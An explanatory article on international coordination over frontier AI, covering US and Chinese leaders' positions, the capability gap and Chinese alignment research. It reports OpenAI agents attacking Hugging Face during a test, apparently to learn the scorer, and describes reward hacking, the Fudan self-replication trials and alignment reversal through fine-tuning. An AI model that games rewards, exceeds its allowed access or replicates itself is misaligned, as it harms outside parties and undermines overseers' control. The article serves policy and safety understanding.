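# Can China and Western governments agree on rules for frontier AI? International coordination and the place of Chinese researchers in alignment work

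## What there is to agree on, and who would have to agree

International coordination on frontier AI is the attempt by governments, companies and scientists in different countries to agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of those systems, and the two governments treat each other as rivals in this field and many others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, nevertheless raised the idea of working together on safety with a Beijing audience in June 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summits in 2026. An agreement can be anything from a joint declaration to a limit on how large a model anyone may train, and a government willing to sign a declaration may never consider such a limit.

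Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023. In late November 2026, the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the ranking in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In one failure, in July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, during a test meant to measure their hacking skill. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents seemed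 to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as a threshold for extra duties. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute by Epoch's estimate, yet scores 22 points higher on Epoch's capability index, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

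### Why one country's rules may not protect it

Models cross borders. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on private machines and alter them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, spells out what the developer gives up at that moment: it can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair the safeguards for everyone or take the model back. A ban in London or Washington does not remove copies that people already hold. (Nor would everyone want it to. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts.)

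Developers can also transfer abilities without the weights through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of someone else's. Tom's Hardware reports that many in the industry believe Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those labs deny it.

AI accidents and deliberate misuse can both cross borders over the internet. OpenAI's agents got from one company's test to another company's servers, and no border control would have stopped them if those servers had been in Shanghai or Frankfurt. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of studies, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and people use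 Firefox in every country, whatever the local law on AI.

Competition is also an obstacle, because a developer that has to wait for a safety review may lose customers to one that does not. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber reviews of certain closed models, but The Next Web notes that it reportedly leaves out open ones. The competing products are good enough for this to matter. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It is harder to say how much safety rules alone set a developer back. By November 2026 Chinese labs were losing ground, which Tom's Hardware attributed to scarce chips and stronger American defences against distillation.

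### Five kinds of agreement

Going from the easiest to the hardest, governments could agree on the following.

1. Shared principles. Governments state a common aim and promise nothing that anyone could check. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, China, the United States, the EU and the UK all accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

2. Exchange of information. Each side tells the others what it knows about risks and accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with more than 100 contributing experts, does this for scientific evidence; 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. An incident channel, a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack, asks for more, because news of an accident is embarrassing and may be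 useful to a rival.

3. Common testing standards. Governments measure models with the same tasks under the same conditions, and trust the results. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, did so in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published a week after the model came out. Here two allies tested a third country's product. A test that a Chinese institute helped to design, and that covered American models too, would be a good deal harder to arrange.

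4. Bans on particular uses. The parties keep the technology and give up one application of it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement without treaty force.

5. Limits on development itself. States forbid or delay the training of models beyond some point, for instance any run above 10²⁷ FLOP that the parties have not jointly approved. Limits of this kind exist only as proposals.

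With each step, the parties give up more and have more need to check on each other. The order is only a rule of thumb. Washington and Beijing reached their statement on nuclear weapons, a step 4 agreement, without any common test of a model, presumably because neither planned to let a machine decide whether to use those weapons. Parties give up less by accepting a narrow ban on something nobody wants than by opening their best models to foreign examiners. The higher steps also depend on the lower ones. A limit based on what a model can do, and not just on how much compute went into it, needs a measure of ability that all parties accept, which is step 3.

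### The parties

The US president can sign an executive agreement, set export controls and direct federal agencies, but a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, and a successor can reverse most of what a president does alone. The Chinese government can bind every developer on its territory by regulation and ratify a treaty without an opposition to block it, but it has difficulty convincing outsiders that it has kept its word. The European Commission can make commitments about how it enforces the AI Act, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, but member states control defence and national security. The UK mainly offers expertise. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an institute that works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models are widely used, but the institute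 is not a regulator and depends on developers' consent.

The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Each can promise to test, delay or withhold its own models, but none can bind a competitor. The United Nations can convene negotiations and scientific panels, but General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and the United States and China each hold a veto in the Security Council.

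Wide membership is useful for the first three steps and does little harm. A limit on development could start with two signatories, but it would be close to pointless without those two.

### How far apart American and Chinese models are

A government that is ahead in AI has a lead to protect, and one that is behind may suspect that any limit would keep it behind. American models are ahead, but estimates of their lead vary depending on who measures it and how.

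Epoch AI's estimate, published in May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons nearly coincide because, as Epoch AI had noted in an earlier study, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and frontier American ones are closed, though Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights and OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss-120b. Epoch scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the rounds. The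 average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to exceed the closed one's, the lag was six months.

Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger than its index shows. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and American labs do not always release their best models, so the index cannot include them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, its private-test figures may rely on outside hosting companies that run the Chinese models badly.

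The July 2026 study by UK AISI covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, the institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks have no live defenders, and the study cannot show whether open models will match the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

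That last omission is important. When UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 through the same network attack later that month, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the engine of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did so in 20 cases on average. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what the models can do if the frontier advanced sharply in those months. By October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

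The estimated gap can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of model. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek had reported implied a gap of about two months. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software task that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Chinese readers will notice that CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, but it committed to its list of tests in advance.

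The same effect partly explains why the headlines of late 2026 contradict each other. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) described an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the American lead on the LiveBench benchmark at a record low of 3%, with best scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap could reach nine months. It cited a different index, whose publisher had recently changed its method, on which the top American model scored 65 and the top Chinese model 47. A gap in scores can't be read directly as a gap in time, because on a test that is fairly easy for both models, several months of progress may add only two or three points.

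Most estimates that measure the gap in time put it between four and nine months, and the upper half of that range looks more likely for difficult tasks that developers cannot practise on. The gap has been roughly that size for years. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly from 2023 to late 2025 and found an average gap of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. If that holds, a safety rule that only American developers obey would keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for well under a year, until a model that anyone can download caught up.

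## What AI company leaders have asked for, from 2023 to 2026

The heads of American AI companies have asked for international rules since 2023, but what they want from China has changed twice. Sam Altman of OpenAI first invited Chinese researchers to help. A year later, he and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were asking the US government to keep the country ahead of China. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and a lead over it. His main competitors backed the essay's call to slow down but did not comment on what it said about China.

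### A world agency and a speech in Beijing

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate before then. The major governments could set up a single project for existing efforts to join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the best models' capabilities grow each year. They said the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to audit any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power and to restrict what it deployed.

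The founders wrote that companies and open-source projects working below the threshold should need no licences or audits. They wanted the agency to deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave each country to settle matters such as what an AI may say. That makes Chinese membership easier to imagine, since Beijing is unlikely to let foreign inspectors overrule its censors. The founders thought stopping AI development altogether was unrealistic because, they wrote, it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

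They named no country and set no date. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, individual countries could follow, and the agency would come last. OpenAI did some of what it proposed for companies. In July 2023 it formed a team to work out how to control superintelligent systems and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. In December 2023 it published a framework that ties safeguards to a model's measured abilities. The yearly limit on capability was not adopted at the time, though Amodei proposed something close to it three years later.

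Altman gave his Beijing speech by video link on 10 June 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Business Standard. He said that China has some of the best AI talent in the world, and that alignment is so difficult that it needs the best minds from everywhere. He hoped that Chinese researchers would "make great contributions here", according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*. He also wanted China to help shape the guardrails for powerful systems. Caixin Global's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) quotes him as saying that the stakes for global cooperation "have never been higher".

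Of these two requests, only the one for shared guardrails requires agreement between officials in both capitals, and Altman could not speak for either government. Researchers can contribute to alignment by publishing their results, even if governments don't trust each other.

His host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, about a dozen well-known Americans and Britons took part, including Max Tegmark of MIT, Yann LeCun of Meta and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google. Anthropic and Nvidia also sent speakers. But the programme also included people from Huawei and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, and Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines*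 noted that the United States had blacklisted Huawei and sanctioned iFlytek.

This is a rather weak criticism of Altman, since speaking at the same conference as a sanctioned company transfers nothing to that company. It is more serious as a warning about his proposal, because much of the talent he was praising works for organisations that American law treats as a danger. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the academy itself on its list of restricted foreign organisations.

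### From partner to rival

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman argued that there were only two options: either the United States and its allies would lead and AI would spread democratic values, or authoritarian governments would lead and use AI to strengthen their own power. He asked the US government for tighter security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exporting chips and technology. But he still thought that setting worldwide norms would require talking to China. That month OpenAI also began to block developers in China who had been using its models.

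Amodei set out the fullest version of the new position three months later, in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of the essay is about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end, but the part on politics proposes an "entente" of democracies. This coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It could then threaten adversaries with its military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that joined. More and more countries would join, until even the strongest adversary found it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. This plan also ends in an agreement with China, but only after China has lost the competition. OpenAI's 2023 plan called for agreeing on rules before the most dangerous systems were built, without requiring any country to win first.

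In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked the incoming Trump administration for strong export controls. Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, but Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

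He argued that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling steadily for years, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. He complained to ChinaTalk that people new to the subject had missed the earlier steps in that decline. Developers spend such savings on training a smarter model, he said, so efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If China could get those millions, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

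The last step is the weak point, because a lead lasts only if the leader can use its first powerful systems to pull further ahead before the rival catches up. Amodei offered this only as a possibility. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's later writing, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead in AI is a lead in, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

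Anthropic acted in line with its chief executive's views. In December 2025, its witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). By then the company had also barred Chinese-owned customers anywhere in the world. In a May 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering the advantage they already had.

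Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, was blunter. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this advertisement, which is useful context for what Wang wrote 22 months later.

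### Slowing down, with conditions for China

By 2026 Amodei had come to think that AI was moving faster than the governments meant to deal with it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic argued in that policy that governments should have the power to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks.

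At the end of July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

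Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, permanently. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents.

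2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

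In an essay reported in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He therefore wanted to keep the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports two further conditions: stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

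If American companies alone took an extra year or two, they would lose their lead of four to nine months well before the time was up. So Amodei needs either Beijing's agreement or export controls to slow Chinese developers without it. This calculation is rough, because a slower American frontier would also slow any Chinese lab that relies on distillation. But it suggests that his second step can't provide the extra year or two without the third step or the controls, and using the controls makes the third step harder to reach.

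"Pacing" is itself hard to define and measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it followed its own procedures, but before they could judge whether it is advancing too fast, someone would have to define the speed.

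The replies came quickly. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the general idea but doubted that research would slow down. He thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would address misuse by customers but not accidents inside a laboratory. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 noted in *Chiny wbrew trendowi* that none of the three took up the demands concerning China.

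Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman answered that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

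Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the supporters that these accounts name. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he makes a balance of power the foundation of safety. He finds it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom, and he distrusts the idea that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path. If he is right, letting a few companies and two governments set the pace for everyone could itself be dangerous. He does support one kind of restraint, which is for all labs, including Meta's, to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people and customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. A company that did this would also slow its research.

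In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that the company had taken first steps towards the rest. His position on China was the same as in September. He welcomed the incident hotline that the White House was setting up with Beijing and wanted more cooperation on safety, but still supported the export controls. He repeated that democracies must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first.

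Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published his own essay on 22 November. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpoge had announced a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. Wang concluded that raw intelligence no longer held AI back. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, and he attacked the "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and developers need only make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

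Wang addressed all this to the industry. The press accounts mention no request to a government and nothing about China, although he had bought the page about winning the AI war. He asked for action "meaningfully different" from the industry's default path, and The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path itself. In a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI).

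### Answers from China

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The day before, the state-run Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and a disguised plan to contain China.

Guo objected to how Amodei had spoken about China. In the remarks that KPBS quotes, he neither accepted nor rejected slower development, so they should not be read as a Chinese refusal to slow down. They do suggest that Beijing is unlikely to discuss the pace of AI with people who announce in advance that the purpose is to keep China second.

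A freelance policy adviser made much the same point in a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The letter adds that hostile language may also do harm in the West, and cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. The letter concedes that the study dealt with the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. Trump and Xi still went ahead with their meeting.

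Chinese officials also fear a rival's lead. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article the same weekend accusing hostile forces of using AI for propaganda against China. He named Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats. According to KPBS, he also complained that "certain nations" exploit their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

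Some Chinese scientists had asked for limits much earlier. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Hinton and other Western researchers in calling for red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which is close to what Amodei asked for in November 2026.

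The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks and has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. If so, they lack the main reason Amodei and Wang give for slowing down, and an appeal based on that reason will not persuade them.

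Opinion in the Communist Party may be moving faster. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

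### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the companies make two accusations that people often confuse. The first is that executives talk about international rules to delay laws at home. The second is that they want rules that would preserve their companies' lead.

There is good evidence that companies have used competition with China as an argument against domestic regulation. Transformer cites Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Senate, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In a later essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. Both men invoked a race with China, but neither was asking for a treaty, so these cases do not show that calls for global rules are a delaying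 tactic.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is closer to what the critics describe. Ten days after Altman's Beijing speech, TIME reported that the company had earlier pressed EU officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. A company that wants a world agency for future systems and lighter duties on the ones it is selling has an obvious interest in which rules come first. But OpenAI had said openly that it did not want strict rules for current models, and its plan put national rules before the international body. The charge of delay hardly fits Amodei in 2026. He first committed his company to outside evaluators and then asked for legislation, without waiting for China on either.

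The accusation about preserving a lead is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning that race. When Amodei published his essay, the company was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company gains if everyone slows down together. It gains even more if export controls on its foreign competitors stay in place, which is roughly what the Global Times said.

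One reply is that Amodei held these views before they suited Anthropic so well. He wanted to restrict China's access to chips in 2024, well before Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he has an interest in saying so. Altman also supported the slowdown, although his company had fallen behind. His support carries some weight, because a freeze would disadvantage the company in second place. It would carry more if he had promised to train more slowly, but he promised only to admit evaluators.

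The China conditions would help Anthropic whatever Amodei's reasons for them, and they rest on his claim that a Chinese lead would be far more dangerous than an American one. Bauschard sees a contradiction, asking why we should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei could reply that careful developers need a lead to have time for safety work. This argument depends on their willingness to use the lead that way, and embedded evaluators would give outsiders a first chance to see whether they do.

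Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects to Amodei as the messenger. Amodei had cheerfully told CBS News that he takes "a hawkish position on China", and Shultz was relieved that Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner for Xi instead of Amodei. Karpf answers the question in his title by saying that the industry should not police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly address Karpf's concern because legislators would set the pace, though they would work from principles drafted by the head of the leading company.

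## Chinese researchers and their part in alignment work

Sam Altman told a Beijing audience that China has some of the world's best AI talent and that alignment work needs it. Counts of researchers support his claim about talent, but they cover all AI research, of which alignment is a small part. Far fewer Chinese researchers work on alignment and related safety problems, though their output has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to more than fifty a month.

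### How many of the best researchers are Chinese

The usual source is the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo sampled authors with a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It counted everyone in the sample (675 people in 2019) as top-tier and looked up where each had studied and where each worked. It used the country of the first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for two years.

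| Share of top-tier authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Close to half of the top-tier authors in 2022 were of Chinese origin, but only 28% worked in China. Among top researchers at American companies and institutions, people with a first degree from China had come to outnumber those with one from the United States. The share with Chinese first degrees was nearly 40%, up from 27% in 2019, according to Mai (2025), in *Think Tank*.

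"Top-tier" is a generous label, because an author with one accepted paper counts as much as someone who changed the field. Research that a company keeps to itself does not count. Classifying researchers by the country of their first degree also misplaces some of them, such as a student from Shanghai who went to college in Boston. The 2022 figures are old for this field, and the Chinese share has probably risen since, given how fast it was rising then.

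More Chinese researchers now stay in China. An older MacroPolo estimate covered about 2,800 Chinese authors at NeurIPS over roughly a decade and found about three-quarters of them outside China, mostly in the United States. In the 2019 sample, 56% of researchers with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. The two counts used different methods, so the change is only approximate, but the 2022 tracker also noted that more of these researchers were choosing to stay.

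### Who stays in America and who goes home

Sheehan, who had worked on the first tracker, and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked in the United States. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The share who stayed is close to the older pattern. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to a Georgetown University study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*.

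The ten who went to China are a small but important group. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

A study of DeepSeek seems to give the opposite result. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the United States, most went back to China.

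Each study's result depends largely on whom it chose to study. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers who already had positions in America. The Hoover study began with people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou, so most of them live in China. Neither figure gives the chance that a Chinese student who arrives in California this year will stay. Thirteen people are also too few to show whether a longer stay makes a difference.

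A different Hoover figure is more useful for judging Altman's proposal. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. The 2025 edition of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of those with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. An offer of jobs in San Francisco would miss much of this talent.

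### What Chinese alignment researchers have done

Yang Yaodong leads a team at Peking University that publishes as PKU-Alignment. Tsinghua University has several groups, including Huang Minlie's, which built SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on topics such as bias, mental health and illegal activity. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme and also trains its own models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted Altman's speech, builds models and does some safety work. Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

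*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023), one of the Peking University team's best-known papers, addresses a flaw in the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters have to give a single verdict on an answer that may be both helpful and harmful. The team instead asked raters separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer, and trained a model on each set of replies. One model predicts a reward R for helpfulness, and the other predicts a cost C for harm. The chatbot then learns to maximise R − λC. The weight λ rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below, so the chatbot becomes as helpful as it can within that limit.

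After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers to the test questions fell from about 53% to under 3%. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA. It was small and had few safeguards, so a frontier model would have much less room to improve. The method is general, and the team published its code and data.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues, also at Peking University, tested how well alignment training lasts. They trained models towards a desired behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then trained them again on a small amount of data that encouraged the opposite. The desired behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached the behaviour they had learned in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Larger models, and models with more pre-training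 data, reverted more strongly.

The team explains this by treating a model as a compressed copy of its training data. Alignment data makes up a tiny part of that data, so further training disturbs what the model learned from it far more than what it learned from the rest. This is a problem for open-weight models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, because anyone can train them further.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves, one of the dangers that Chinese and Western scientists had named in Beijing in March 2024. They let two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, run commands on a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*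 (2024), claims more than these trials showed. The models were following instructions on a machine without serious defences, and the trials did not test whether a model would copy itself against its operators' wishes.

Company laboratories contribute too. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the team concluded reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended, is "not a bug that can be patched" but comes with sustained training towards an imperfect goal. OpenAI named the same fault as a main cause of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese team that found a good remedy would help American developers as well as its own company.

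### How much work there is

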